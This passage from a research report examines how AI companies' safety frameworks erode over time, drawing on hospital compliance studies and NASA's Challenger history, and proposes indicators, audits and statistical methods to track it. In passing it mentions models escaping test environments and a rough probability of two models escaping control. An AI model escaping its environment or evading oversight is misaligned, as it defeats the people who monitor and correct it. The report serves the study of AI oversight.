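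METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public report's wording understated how close the company might be to that threshold, though it wasn't clearly false.

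Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Misleading investors in such a filing can have legal consequences. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration. But it means that Anthropic didn't accept that its July models had met the threshold.

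The timing suggests that METR's work may have influenced the decision, though Anthropic could have been about to reach it anyway. Three months passed between a public statement that AI's effect was below a factor of two and an announcement that the company had met the threshold. During that time, only people with access to the private report could see how narrow the margin was.

#### How independent was the check?

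Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's work. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, on the grounds that the information could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and say where important evidence was missing. But readers can't check much of the reasoning, and METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

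An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), gave Anthropic even more control. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after receiving its comments. Anthropic used its power much more lightly in that October review than it did in November, when METR had seen far more and Anthropic intervened heavily.

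## Do AI commitments erode for the same reasons as hospital rules?

AI commitments erode for only some of the same reasons as hospital rules. Heavy workloads, staff turnover and fading attention weaken hospital routines, and they could do the same to routine safety work at AI companies. But the best-documented erosion at AI companies came from leaders rewriting the rules, often with competitors in mind, and nurses have no equivalent power.

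### Tired and busy staff

Handwashing declines even within a single shift. Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work on Rule Compliance*, used electronic badges to track 4,157 caregivers in 35 hospitals over more than 13.7 million occasions for hand hygiene. Compliance fell from an average of about 43% in the first hour of work to 35% in the last hour of a 12-hour shift, according to AHRQ PSNet's *The impact of time at work and time off from work on rule compliance* (2015). The decline was faster on more intense shifts, and compliance recovered more after longer breaks between shifts.

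Tiredness alone can't explain a decline over several years, because rest restores compliance. It does affect which tasks people neglect first. The researchers call handwashing a "secondary task", meaning an important task that staff don't see as their main job. As people tire, they neglect these tasks to protect the main job. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Taking a Break Could Mean Life or Death*, Katherine Milkman, one of the researchers, thinks the problem could arise anywhere, though the team tested it only in hospitals.

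Workload has a less consistent effect. Chang, Schweizer and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of workload on hand hygiene compliance*, analysed 42,349 occasions when intensive care staff should have cleaned their hands. Compliance stayed at about 40% until staff faced 30 occasions an hour, then fell by about 1% for each additional one. Some of the fall occurred because doctors, who complied less than nurses, did more of the work at busy times.

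*Drastic hourly changes in hand hygiene workload and performance rates* (Moore, Arbogast and colleagues, 2024) also found lower compliance at busier hours. However, workload peaked at 10 a.m. and compliance was lowest at 5 p.m., so tiredness late in the day shift may matter too. *Getting the unexpected* (Scheithauer, Dangel and colleagues, 2013) found no association between workload and hand cleaning on one ward in Basel. But it measured how often staff cleaned their hands per patient per day, not the share of times they did so when they should have. If busy staff needed to clean their hands more often, that count could stay steady while compliance fell.

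Safety testing is arguably a secondary task at a company whose main work is building and selling models. If so, staff are most likely to cut it short when a launch is close. Nobody has published data that could test this at an AI company.

### Turnover, forgetting and weak norms

The hand hygiene studies in Jakarta and Rome didn't show whether trained staff had gone back to old habits or left. Both seem to have happened at a hospital in Faranah, Guinea. *Mixed methods study evaluating the implementation of the WHO hand hygiene strategy* reports that knowledge scores rose after training and later fell to 64%, still above their starting level. The researchers attribute the decline partly to turnover, but scores also rose and fell among the 22 workers who took the test all three times. That group is small, and the test measured knowledge rather than behavior.

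Losing a key person can also end a programme. *Factors influencing the long-term sustainment of quality improvements* describes addiction treatment agencies that struggled especially to keep up their improvements after their data analyst left. Six agencies no longer employed anyone who had taken part in the original programme, and none of the six had sustained it. But an agency in trouble might lose both its staff and its programme, so turnover may not have been the cause.

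Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, all prominent safety staff, left OpenAI and criticised it publicly. Such departures may leave a company with fewer people who remember why a commitment mattered and would defend it. But Kokotajlo said he resigned because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, so weaker commitments may also cause some departures.

Fading attention explains what has happened to AI companies' written frameworks less well than it explains the erosion of hospital rules. Ontario's hospital staff lost their fear of COVID, but AI companies have kept revisiting their frameworks. A company could still stop paying attention to a single clause while working on the document as a whole.

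According to *‘Broken hospital windows’*, limited evidence suggests that hospital staff often take small shortcuts and that colleagues often tolerate them, partly because the shortcuts save time. Staff may not recognise their colleagues' influence. In *Adherence to basic hygiene routines in an infectious disease setting*, a survey of 69 hospital workers, 59% completely rejected the idea that they matched their hand hygiene to their colleagues'. Unlike hospitals, AI companies don't yet have a settled standard to fall short of, so what their competitors do can easily become the norm.

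### How NASA came to accept a known fault

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. She expected to find that managers had knowingly broken safety rules, but the records showed that NASA had consistently followed a clear decision procedure, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts.

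The fault was in the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas inside the shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for any erosion of these seals, but engineers found some after the second shuttle flight. They calculated that the seal could survive more erosion than they had found, and accepted the damage. Vaughan explains in her chapter of a NASA history volume (2006) that this first decision became the precedent for later ones.

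The evidence that followed was easy to misread. Sometimes a flight with little or no damage followed a flight with damage, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Unusually bad damage seemed to come from freak conditions that wouldn't recur. Eventually erosion happened so often that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. NASA downgraded the problem in its official risk categories, and every safe return made the next launch easier to approve.

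On the night before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. Normally they had to show that a flight was safe, but this time managers asked them to prove that it was unsafe, and they didn't have enough data to do so. Thiokol's managers overruled them. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

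NASA's later reforms also eroded. In *System Effects*, Vaughan describes the usual explanation as "institutionalized laxity and forgetting", in which attention surges after an accident, then daily work takes over and old habits return. She couldn't tell how much of this happened at NASA, because budget cuts and political demands had also undone many of the changes. NASA never fully made one of the most important changes, so its safety offices still got their money from the activities they were supposed to check. For years, NASA treated damage from falling foam as a maintenance problem, and in 2003 foam fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia.

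### Is the same thing happening at AI companies?

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that AI commitments may erode for the same reasons. They take four mechanisms from research on the Challenger disaster and others, and look for each at AI companies.

Production pressure makes people treat safety work as an obstacle, and eventually those who want to wait have to prove their case. Barkett and colleagues identify commercial competition and rivalry between the United States and China as sources of this pressure on AI companies. Despite this pressure, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work on new models in 2026.

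False assurance from past success means treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Each model released without a catastrophe can make it harder to argue for stricter tests on the next. This effect is plausible when warnings are ambiguous, but OpenAI paused training and tightened its controls in response to an obvious failure, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

Structural secrecy occurs when the division of work and layers of management keep people from seeing how serious a problem is, even if nobody hides anything. At NASA everyone knew about the O-rings, but senior reviewers relied on the project engineers' assessment of the risk. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which partly melted down in 1979, operators had handled small faults informally for years, so the information never reached anyone who could see the larger pattern. The evidence about AI companies comes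 mostly from former employees, who are more likely than current ones to think that managers ignored safety concerns.

The fourth mechanism, the erosion of independent oversight, applies only partly to AI companies. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis for the American aviation regulator, and the regulator's managers overruled their own engineers. AI companies similarly write, test and enforce their own frameworks, but they have never had an independent regulator of that kind. Outside scrutiny of them has increased a little, with METR's reviews and the new laws in California and the European Union.

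#### Cases that ended in disaster

Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters because investigators had documented them unusually well. They acknowledge that the cases show how the dynamics of drift work, "not how often they end in failure". To estimate that, researchers would also need to study comparable organisations that faced the same pressures but had no disaster. The paper also cites a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. That suggests the pattern is widespread, but the review covered studies that had applied the concept of drift, so it can't provide that comparison.

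NASA's record shows that the pressures don't always lead to drift. The agency always stopped flights to fix problems that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. It kept flying when a fault was ambiguous and the shuttle seemed to tolerate it. Most evidence about dangerous AI capabilities is also ambiguous, which is a better reason to worry than the three disasters.

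Barkett and colleagues also accept that the AI companies' revisions could reflect learning. They suggest that revisions should follow new information about safety if they reflect learning, and competitive events if they reflect normalization. OpenAI tightened its controls in response to new evidence, which fits learning, while Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its promise to pause, which fits normalization.

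However, this test could classify too many cases as normalization. At NASA, people gradually came to accept the erosion without anyone deciding to abandon the standard, whereas Anthropic's leaders dropped their promise openly. Competition may have led them to a bad decision, but they knew what they were giving up. Vaughan's account fits the slow acceptance of incomplete tests or unexplained model behaviour better than the open rewriting of a commitment.

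### When rivals set the standard

Competition can weaken safeguards without anyone becoming careless. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the research organisation GovAI, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with a framework judged risk partly by comparison with other companies' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, though Microsoft's and Amazon's wording only implies the comparison.

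Comparisons with rivals rest on marginal risk, the extra risk that a model adds to some baseline. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model with weak safeguards, a company can argue that its own strong safeguards no longer make the world much safer. Meta's 2025 framework made this comparison part of the threshold itself. A model was critical only if a catastrophe would not occur "without this particular model". A comparable model from a rival could therefore keep Meta's below the threshold, without Meta having to invoke an exception.

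To use the argument properly, a company must show that the rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. All three are hard to show because companies struggle to assess even their own models and can't see many of a rival's safeguards.

The last step also depends on the type of harm. For a terrorist who wants help with a weapon, GovAI's Williams and colleagues identify three conditions that make the argument stronger: the terrorist knows about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using both models together. These conditions may often not hold.

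The argument is weaker for accidents, such as harmful medical advice, because more people are exposed when a second company lowers its safeguards. It is weaker still for loss of control. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

Safeguards could fall in two ways. In a sudden race to the bottom, one company drops its protections and several others quickly follow to avoid losing business. In the slow version, which Williams and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic, each company accepts a small increase in risk and nobody tracks the total. If companies treat any increase of up to 5% as small, ten such decisions could raise total risk by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

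OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival should slow a collapse in safeguards, but OpenAI could still weaken its own as the rival does. The brief analyses what the clauses allow and doesn't report any company using one. Hospitals have no similar rule that lets a ward cut back on handwashing because the hospital across town has more infections.

### Why companies announce some changes and not others

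Structural secrecy could also explain why companies leave so many changes out of their changelogs. The people who write a changelog describe the revision by theme, as they understood it, and may not notice every commitment that changed under each theme. Zhu found that companies mentioned many changes only in general terms, which fits this explanation. But structural secrecy doesn't explain why companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them.

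Zhu thinks this difference fits decoupling better. In research on organisations, decoupling means that what an organisation actually does separates from the formal structure it shows outsiders. A decoupled organisation would advertise its new safeguards and say less about the ones it had loosened. Removed commitments had an especially high strict rate, at 74%.

The evidence for decoupling is suggestive but not strong. Companies did not fully identify 62% of their new commitments, which should be the easiest changes to advertise. The gap between weakenings and strengthenings also nearly disappears on the lenient reading. A statistical test of the difference (p = 0.022) treats every change as independent, although changes in the same revision share one changelog and often the same writers. Much of the silence probably comes from structural secrecy and some from reluctance to describe losses,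 neither of which requires an intent to deceive.

Hospitals provide a clearer example of decoupling, because researchers in Adelaide could compare the checklist records with what happened in the operating theatre, while Zhu could only compare documents.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The most important difference is that nurses can't rewrite the protocol. When they skip handwashing, the rule stays the same and researchers can measure the shortfall. An AI company that falls short of its safety framework can change the framework to match what it does, and an auditor using the new text would then find full compliance.

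The decisions also differ in frequency. Moore and colleagues recorded between 49 and 184 occasions for hand hygiene per hospital unit per hour, depending on the time of day, or well over a thousand a day. Missing one usually does no harm, and there are enough of them for a compliance rate to be meaningful. A company may face the decision whether to halt a dangerous model only once, so it won't have formed a habit, and a single failure could matter more than years of good conduct.

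Hospitals get feedback on hand cleaning from infections, though it is imprecise. Knowledge at Wharton cites a Swiss study in which each one-point rise in hand cleaning went with 3.9 fewer infections per 1,000 admissions. Dai and colleagues used that figure to estimate that raising American compliance by 8.7 points could prevent up to 1.2 million infections a year. That estimate must be too high, because American acute care hospitals had only a little over 700,000 infections in 2011, according to UCLA Anderson Review. AI companies have even less feedback about catastrophes. They get some warning from jailbreaks and escapes from test environments, but these may reveal little about the worst risks.

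A hospital that keeps compliance with a rule at 80% provides roughly the same protection from year to year, but an AI company that keeps the same safeguards may provide less protection over time, because a more capable model can do more damage and attracts more determined thieves. Measuring retained gain would not reveal this decline. Promises also become harder to keep as models improve, so a company may easily make a commitment that is very hard to fulfill when it comes due.

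Finally, only about a dozen companies have safety frameworks, too few for researchers to average out their peculiarities. The companies also watch each other closely, so if one changes its safeguards, its rivals may change theirs in response. They therefore can't serve as a comparison group for each other, as wards still waiting for the intervention did in hospital trials.

### Would borrowed practices become empty rituals?

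Given these differences, borrowing practices from medicine might do little good or even some harm. Engineers could complete a checklist without thinking, and managers could point to the completed form as proof of safety. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, a 2023 forum post about safety at AI companies, warns that staff who don't believe in a risk will try to get around the procedures, and calls many security procedures "security theater". Barkett and colleagues think normalization often works through people following the rules, which adds to this concern.

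In medicine, Ontario's checklist figures and the results of England's copy of the Michigan programme support the objection. Changing a culture can also take longer than AI companies have. The forum post discusses a group of five hospitals in Iowa that reported far fewer serious safety events after eight years of work, though its writer isn't sure whether to believe the figures.

Hospital research offers more than checklists. It shows how researchers discovered that the forms were unreliable, and which conditions made people take a step seriously. In Auckland, for example, more people paid attention when the surgeon or anaesthetist led the checklist than when a nurse did. Practices have also moved between very different fields before. *Out of this world* recommends that surgeons adopt the briefings, clear roles and open challenge that NASA crews use.

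This reply works for the methods but only partly for the remedies. An AI company could reasonably have someone independent watch a safety test instead of relying on the form, because the reasons to distrust self-reporting are much the same as in hospitals. But it would need its own evidence that a particular checklist or feedback meeting makes its models safer.

### Which findings carry over

The hospital evidence is most useful for judging records of compliance. At AI companies, as in hospitals, people may have to record whether they did a step that delays their main work, so their records are likely to overstate how often they did it. The gap in Adelaide can't be used to estimate the size of that error at an AI company.

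The hospital findings on workload, turnover and lost attention probably apply to lapses in recurring work at AI companies, such as testing each new model, reviewing who can access the weights, and responding to monitoring alerts. They provide little evidence about a decision to halt development, which a few senior people would make under intense scrutiny. The rates of decline measured in hospitals don't apply to either the recurring work or the decision to halt.

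Hospital studies are least useful for predicting when a company will weaken the text of its commitments. We can't use a half-life from a hospital study in Jakarta or Rome to estimate when a company will rewrite a threshold. It is better to look at how much the commitment burdens the company, how its competitors behave and how freely it can revise the commitment.

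## How could erosion at AI companies be measured?

One person with a spreadsheet could measure much of the erosion that happens in public by tracking individual commitments from a fixed date, with separate counts of weakened wording, lapses in practice and compliance only on paper. Most of the evidence for the last category is in internal records, so the person would need help from people with access to them.

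### One commitment per row

Each row of the spreadsheet records one commitment's exact wording, the date it took effect, what triggers it, who must act, what they must do and by when. Vague terms, such as the "material increase in performance" that obliges Google to run new evaluations, need a working definition before the next release, so that nobody decides what they mean after seeing the result. An observer might define a "material increase" as a gain of ten points on any of five named tests.

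Wang and colleagues gave a company zero on a White House indicator whether it had done nothing or had only failed to publish what it did. It would be better to record each commitment as kept, broken or unknown. If 20 commitments come due in a year and an observer can confirm that the company kept 12 and broke three, the other five are unknown, so the share kept is between 60% and 85%. The more the company leaves undisclosed, the wider this range is.

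The baseline is a saved copy of every relevant document on a chosen date. Observers can start from Zhu's published collection of 43 framework files, each with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later edit. Saving copies matters because companies withdraw old texts. For example, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document written to satisfy California's law, has a changelog covering four versions, but Anthropic has removed the first three from its portal, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them.

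The observer should then score the company's conduct against both the baseline and the current text. If the company meets the current text but not the baseline, it has changed the rule, and the observer has to check whether an equivalent protection replaced the old one. If it meets neither, it has lapsed.

### A set of indicators

The nine indicators below are a proposal, not an established standard.

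| Form of erosion | What to count | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening of the text | Share of baseline commitments weakened or removed without an equivalent replacement | Anyone |
| Weakening of the text | Silent revision rate | Anyone |
| Lapse in practice | Days from a model's release to its safety report | Anyone |
| Lapse in practice | Share of releases with all the promised evaluations | Outsiders, in part |
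| Lapse in practice | Working days that outside testers had before release | Outsiders, in part |
| Lapse in practice | Share of deadlines met, and days late | Anyone, for public deadlines |
| Compliance on paper | Share of evaluations that could have changed the decision | Insiders |
| Compliance on paper | Share of the company's conclusions that outside reviewers also reach | Assessors with access |
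| Compliance on paper | Share of safety reviews that delayed, restricted or stopped a release | Mostly insiders |

#### Late and missing reports

The reporting delay is the easiest of these to measure. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, and Fortune (2025) found that it still had no safety report on 9 April. An observer that day should have recorded the time since launch as a minimum delay, because averaging only the models with published reports would leave out the longest delays.

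Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must now submit a safety report before release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Their delay in reporting to the regulator should therefore be zero. The public may still have to wait for a report, so the two delays should be recorded in separate columns.

#### What counts as a release?

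An observer has to decide what counts as a release before calculating the share of releases that had the promised evaluations. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, but its safety report covered only Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a colleague (2026) first wrote that OpenAI had released Pro without safety tests. They then added a correction saying that Pro was probably the Thinking model with extra software that runs it several times and picks the best answer, and that OpenAI had handled Pro versions this way since at least o3-pro.

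If Pro is the same model, the existing tests may cover it. But the extra software can make the system more capable, which is partly why OpenAI had tested the Pro version of GPT-5 separately on biology. The observer could count every separately named product a company sells as a release, then publish a second figure that leaves out products built on a model the company has already tested. If only one of the two figures is falling, the companies may have changed how they package their models rather than how they test them.

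#### Time for outside testers

The EU code treats 20 working days (four weeks) as an appropriate minimum for most outside evaluations. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain that testers with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses with existing tools, but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. They are therefore more likely to miss a dangerous ability.

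*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing periods that companies and testers have disclosed. An AI model did most of the research, with human spot-checks, so anyone using the figures should check them against the original reports. The table shows two series, each covering one tester and one developer. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models.

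| Tester and developer | Model | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| METR, testing for OpenAI | o1-preview, September 2024 | 6 days |
| METR, testing for OpenAI | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 7 days |
| METR, testing for OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | 15 days or three weeks (accounts differ) |
| METR, testing for OpenAI | GPT-5, August 2025 | Three weeks |
| METR, testing for OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Two weeks |
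| UK AI Security Institute, testing for Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 7 days at most |
| UK AI Security Institute, testing for Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 8 days |
| UK AI Security Institute, testing for Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3 working days |

METR's time with OpenAI's models mostly grew, while the institute's time with Anthropic's models shrank at the last release. Three releases are too few to show a trend. But the window before Opus 4.6's release was too short for another tester, Apollo Research, to develop the experiments it needed, so it gave no formal assessment. GPT-5 is the only model that may have met the 20-day standard, since METR first got access to it four weeks before release.

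#### Deadlines

An observer should measure lateness against the original deadline even if the company later moves it. Anthropic's secure research environment, for example, was late by its first deadline but roughly on time by its second. Recording the number of days late also helps, because a yes-or-no score treats policy proposals that arrive a week late the same as xAI's full framework, which Gallagher reports was six months late.

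### Could the test have changed anything?

An evaluation can change a decision only if the company has the results before it decides and some possible result would have led it to decide differently. An assessor can check both conditions in internal records. The company should have written down in advance which result would stop or restrict the release. The test must also have been able to produce that result. If the testers made little effort to draw out the model's abilities, for example, the model could have passed even if it was dangerous.

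Public dates sometimes hint at whether test results could have affected a release. METR got its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and sent OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. That left OpenAI some time to react, but outsiders can't tell whether a bad result would have delayed the launch.

Outside reviewers should see the company's evidence before its conclusion, to test whether they reach the same conclusion on their own. They can then record separately whether they agree with the company's conclusion and whether its evidence supports that conclusion. A single score for agreement would hide the difference between these two judgments. In its reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, for example, METR faulted the supporting argument in one report and accepted the main conclusion of another.

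The number of releases that reviews delayed is harder to interpret. If a company's reviews never delay a release, the company may be approving every model automatically, or its engineers may be fixing problems before the review begins. Assessors could tell the difference by looking for changes that engineers made earlier because they expected reviewers to object.

### What existing trackers cover

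Several groups already do part of this work. The Midas Project's Watchtower logs apparent violations of AI companies' policies and edits to those policies, including unannounced edits. Gallagher sorts some of its cases by whether companies evaded, ignored or changed their rules. These categories resemble the forms of erosion used here, but none matches compliance on paper.

Watchtower is good at finding cases for closer study, but Zhu notes that it doesn't define a measure or report how reliably its staff classify edits. A log of violations also doesn't show how many commitments came due. Ten violations would be alarming if 20 commitments had come due, but much less so if 500 had.

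An earlier tracker from The Midas Project (2025) covered the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments, so failures could be counted as a share of a known total. It found that most of the companies had not fully kept the promise. That is a demanding standard, since a company that missed one part counted the same as one that ignored them all.

The Future of Life Institute's index is better suited to comparisons over time because 35 of its 37 indicators come from the previous edition. But the review panel gained a member, so a small change in a grade may reflect the change in reviewers rather than the company's conduct. The institute also can't verify what companies report, and it doesn't assess how well they protect model weights because companies disclose too little.

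Trackers are themselves hard to sustain. The index draws on AI Lab Watch, which one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, set up. In July 2026, the institute listed AI Lab Watch's last update as September 2025, and his second tracker, AI Safety Claims, had not been updated since that month either. A measurement programme needs staff and money for several years, or its data may stop just as the erosion becomes visible.

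### What only insiders can see

Outsiders usually can't see whether staff shortened a test, whether a manager overruled a safety team, or how a company uses a model before releasing it. Internal auditors, staff surveys and outside assessors could each supply some of this information.

#### An internal audit function

Internal auditors work for a company but report to its board, not to the managers whose work they check. Banks and listed companies routinely have them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers how AI companies could set up such a team. The EU code already requires each signatory to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages the largest risks adequately, but it lets the company decide how to arrange this.

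The auditors could check the models, for example whether dangerous-capability tests measure what they should. They could check the surrounding systems, such as access to the weights and the response to alerts. Or they could check governance, including whether the company follows its own framework.

A company can staff the function in three ways:

- An in-house team knows how the company works, and sensitive information stays inside. But outsiders may think that the company is marking its own homework, and auditors who come from the safety teams may end up checking controls they designed.
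- An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent. It knows less about daily practice, however, and the company has to share secrets with it. A firm that also sells consultancy to the company has a conflict of interest.
- In a mixed model, a permanent head of audit inside the company brings in outside specialists when needed. Gomez and colleagues think this gives the most flexibility, because the head can keep the most sensitive material among internal staff. It also takes more coordination.

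Audits in high-risk areas normally happen once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite a pace of one major model release about every 110 days, so a company could release three models between annual audits. They suggest annual audits for governance, which changes slowly, and more frequent ones for the riskiest areas or after an incident. A quick review of an unexpected problem would take six to eight weeks. Software could continuously check some things, such as access logs, but it costs a lot to set up and someone has to check it too. Every extra audit also takes time from the people doing the safety work.

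Gomez and colleagues divide the information that auditors need into four kinds:

- Structural information, such as policies and board minutes, shows what the company intends.
- Procedural information, such as test methods and system documents, shows how it plans to do it.
- Operational information, such as interviews and incident records, shows what people do.
- Technical information, such as logs, test results and model weights, shows whether the controls work. It is also the most dangerous to leak.

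An audit that covers only the first two kinds could fail to detect that a company complies only on paper. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but it had failed to patch known weaknesses, which attackers then exploited.

This design for an audit function doesn't show that one works at an AI company. The auditors' findings would also go to the board, which might keep them private. The public could learn more if the company published a few counts each year, such as how many required tests staff finished before the release decision.

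#### Asking the staff

A confidential survey could ask staff about specific events. "Did anyone shorten or skip a required test for the last release you worked on?" is better than "Do you think the company takes safety seriously?", because people can answer it from memory and their answers can be compared from year to year. An outside organisation should run the survey and combine the answers of small teams, since a manager could easily identify someone in a team of four.

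People with strong complaints may be more likely to answer a staff survey, and people who fear for their jobs less likely, so the response rate has to appear beside the results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends legal protection for whistleblowers as one way to make AI companies more transparent. Such protection might also make staff more willing to answer a survey honestly. Unlike whistleblowing, a survey can pick up minor lapses that nobody would risk a career to report.

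#### Outside assessors with access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI companies. At the first, auditors spend a few weeks or months testing one system and reading a limited set of documents. At the second, they spend at least several months examining the company more broadly. The third is continuous oversight over several years. The fourth aims to rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say nobody can yet carry out audits at the two highest levels.

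Detecting compliance that exists only on paper requires at least the second level. At this level, auditors repeat a sample of the company's evaluations to see whether staff ran them as described. They read release checklists and records of decisions, and ask staff how decisions are made in practice. They can also use statistical signatures to check whether the model they tested is the one the public is using, which might have settled the dispute over Google's Deep Think. But the two lower levels are better at finding mistakes than deliberate deception.

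An accurate audit of one system can also give a misleading picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may examine a well-protected public product while a riskier internal model goes unchecked. Auditors should choose their own sample from a full list of models. They should also include completed releases, because staff may take more care than usual when they know they are being watched.

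### Did something change after a particular event?

Suppose a company takes longer to publish its safety reports after a rival releases a powerful model. An interrupted time series analysis can show whether the delays were already growing before the release. The analyst fits a line to the earlier delays, extends it past the release, and compares it with the delays that followed. The release may have caused a sudden jump, a steeper trend, or both.

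In a hypothetical example, a company releases ten models at regular intervals, and a rival releases a model between the fifth and the sixth.

| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days until safety report | 3 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 15 | 15 | 17 | 21 | 22 |
| Days expected from the earlier trend | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

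The average delay rises from six days before the rival's release to 18 days after it. But the delay was already growing by about a day per release, and if that trend had continued, the last five reports would have taken 11 days on average. The trend therefore accounts for five of the 12 extra days, which leaves seven that the rival's release might explain.

Fitting a second line to the last five releases separates the jump from the change in trend:

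delay = 3 + n + 5 × after + after × (n − 6)

Here n is the release number, and "after" is 0 for the first five releases and 1 for the rest. The delay jumps by five days at the sixth release and then grows by two days per release instead of one.

These estimates are uncertain because there are only ten releases. The 95% confidence interval is about one to nine days for the jump and −0.4 to 2.4 days per release for the change in slope, so the steeper trend could be chance. Even these intervals assume that a late report doesn't delay the next one, which it might if the same few people write them all.

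The method also can't show that the rival caused the jump. The company might have lost key staff that month, or a new law might have required longer reports. To check, the analyst can look at something else the company publishes regularly and has no competitive reason to delay, such as its reports on misuse. If those became late at the same time, a staff shortage is a more likely cause. The analyst can also repeat the calculation for dates when nothing happened, to see how often a jump of five days appears by chance. They should choose the event before looking at the delays, because AI companies release models so often that nearly any jump will be close to a rival's release.

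### Traps in the numbers

#### Few companies and rare events

METR's list has only twelve companies, so one company can easily change an industry average. Showing each company's record separately is safer. Waiting for more data is slow, since ten releases at intervals of 110 days take nearly three years.

The most important events, such as a safety review delaying a release, are rare. Suppose a sound review process should delay one release in ten. There would still be a 35% chance of no delays in ten releases (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). It would take 29 releases without a delay to bring the chance below 5%, which is almost nine years at a little over three releases a year. Observers can't wait that long, so they need to examine the quality of individual decisions as well as count delays.

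#### Changing definitions

An indicator can appear to improve because somebody redefined it. If the observer has to change what counts as a release or a safety report, they should score at least one year under both definitions. The difference shows how much of the change comes from the new definition.

#### Gaming the indicators

A company that knows observers count the days until a safety report can publish a thin report on launch day. It can also give testers 20 working days with an early version of the model. Charnock and colleagues point out that the model may change during that time, leaving the released version substantially different from the tested one. Each measure of timing therefore needs a check on substance, such as which promised results the first version of the report contained. Assessors can also make gaming harder by not revealing in advance which evaluations they will repeat.

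#### Text that moves without practice

A company's lawyers may soften the wording of its safety framework because a new law has made it enforceable, while its engineers keep testing exactly as before. The commitment has eroded because the company is now free to do less, but the models aren't yet any less safe. Testing can also get worse while the wording stays the same. If an index combines wording and practice into one score, an improvement in the wording can hide a decline in practice.

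A company can also leave its detailed promises in one document and put its legal obligations in another. Gallagher argues that Anthropic did this with its Frontier Compliance Framework, which she describes as much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy and lacking binding safeguards. An auditor who checked only the Framework would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, even if the company had weakened or broken the stronger promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

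## Which commitments are likely to go next?

The commitments most at risk are probably those that are expensive to keep, bind one company but not its rivals, and are about to take effect. This judgement is based on individual cases and on experience in other industries. Past revisions also give a rough rate at which commitments are lost, but that rate varies too much to predict when a particular commitment will go.

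### The chance of surviving a revision

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last, such as patients after an operation. Its basic quantity is the hazard, which is the chance that something still intact at the start of a period fails during it. For a safety commitment, the natural period is one revision of the framework. If the hazard h is the same every time, then:

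chance of surviving k revisions = (1 − h)^k

Zhu traced 536 commitments through twelve revisions and found that companies had weakened, removed or relocated 230 of them, a hazard of 43% per revision. (The earlier figure of 75% was a share of only the commitments that changed, while this one also counts those that stayed the same.) At that rate, 57% of commitments would survive one revision intact, 33% two and 19% three.

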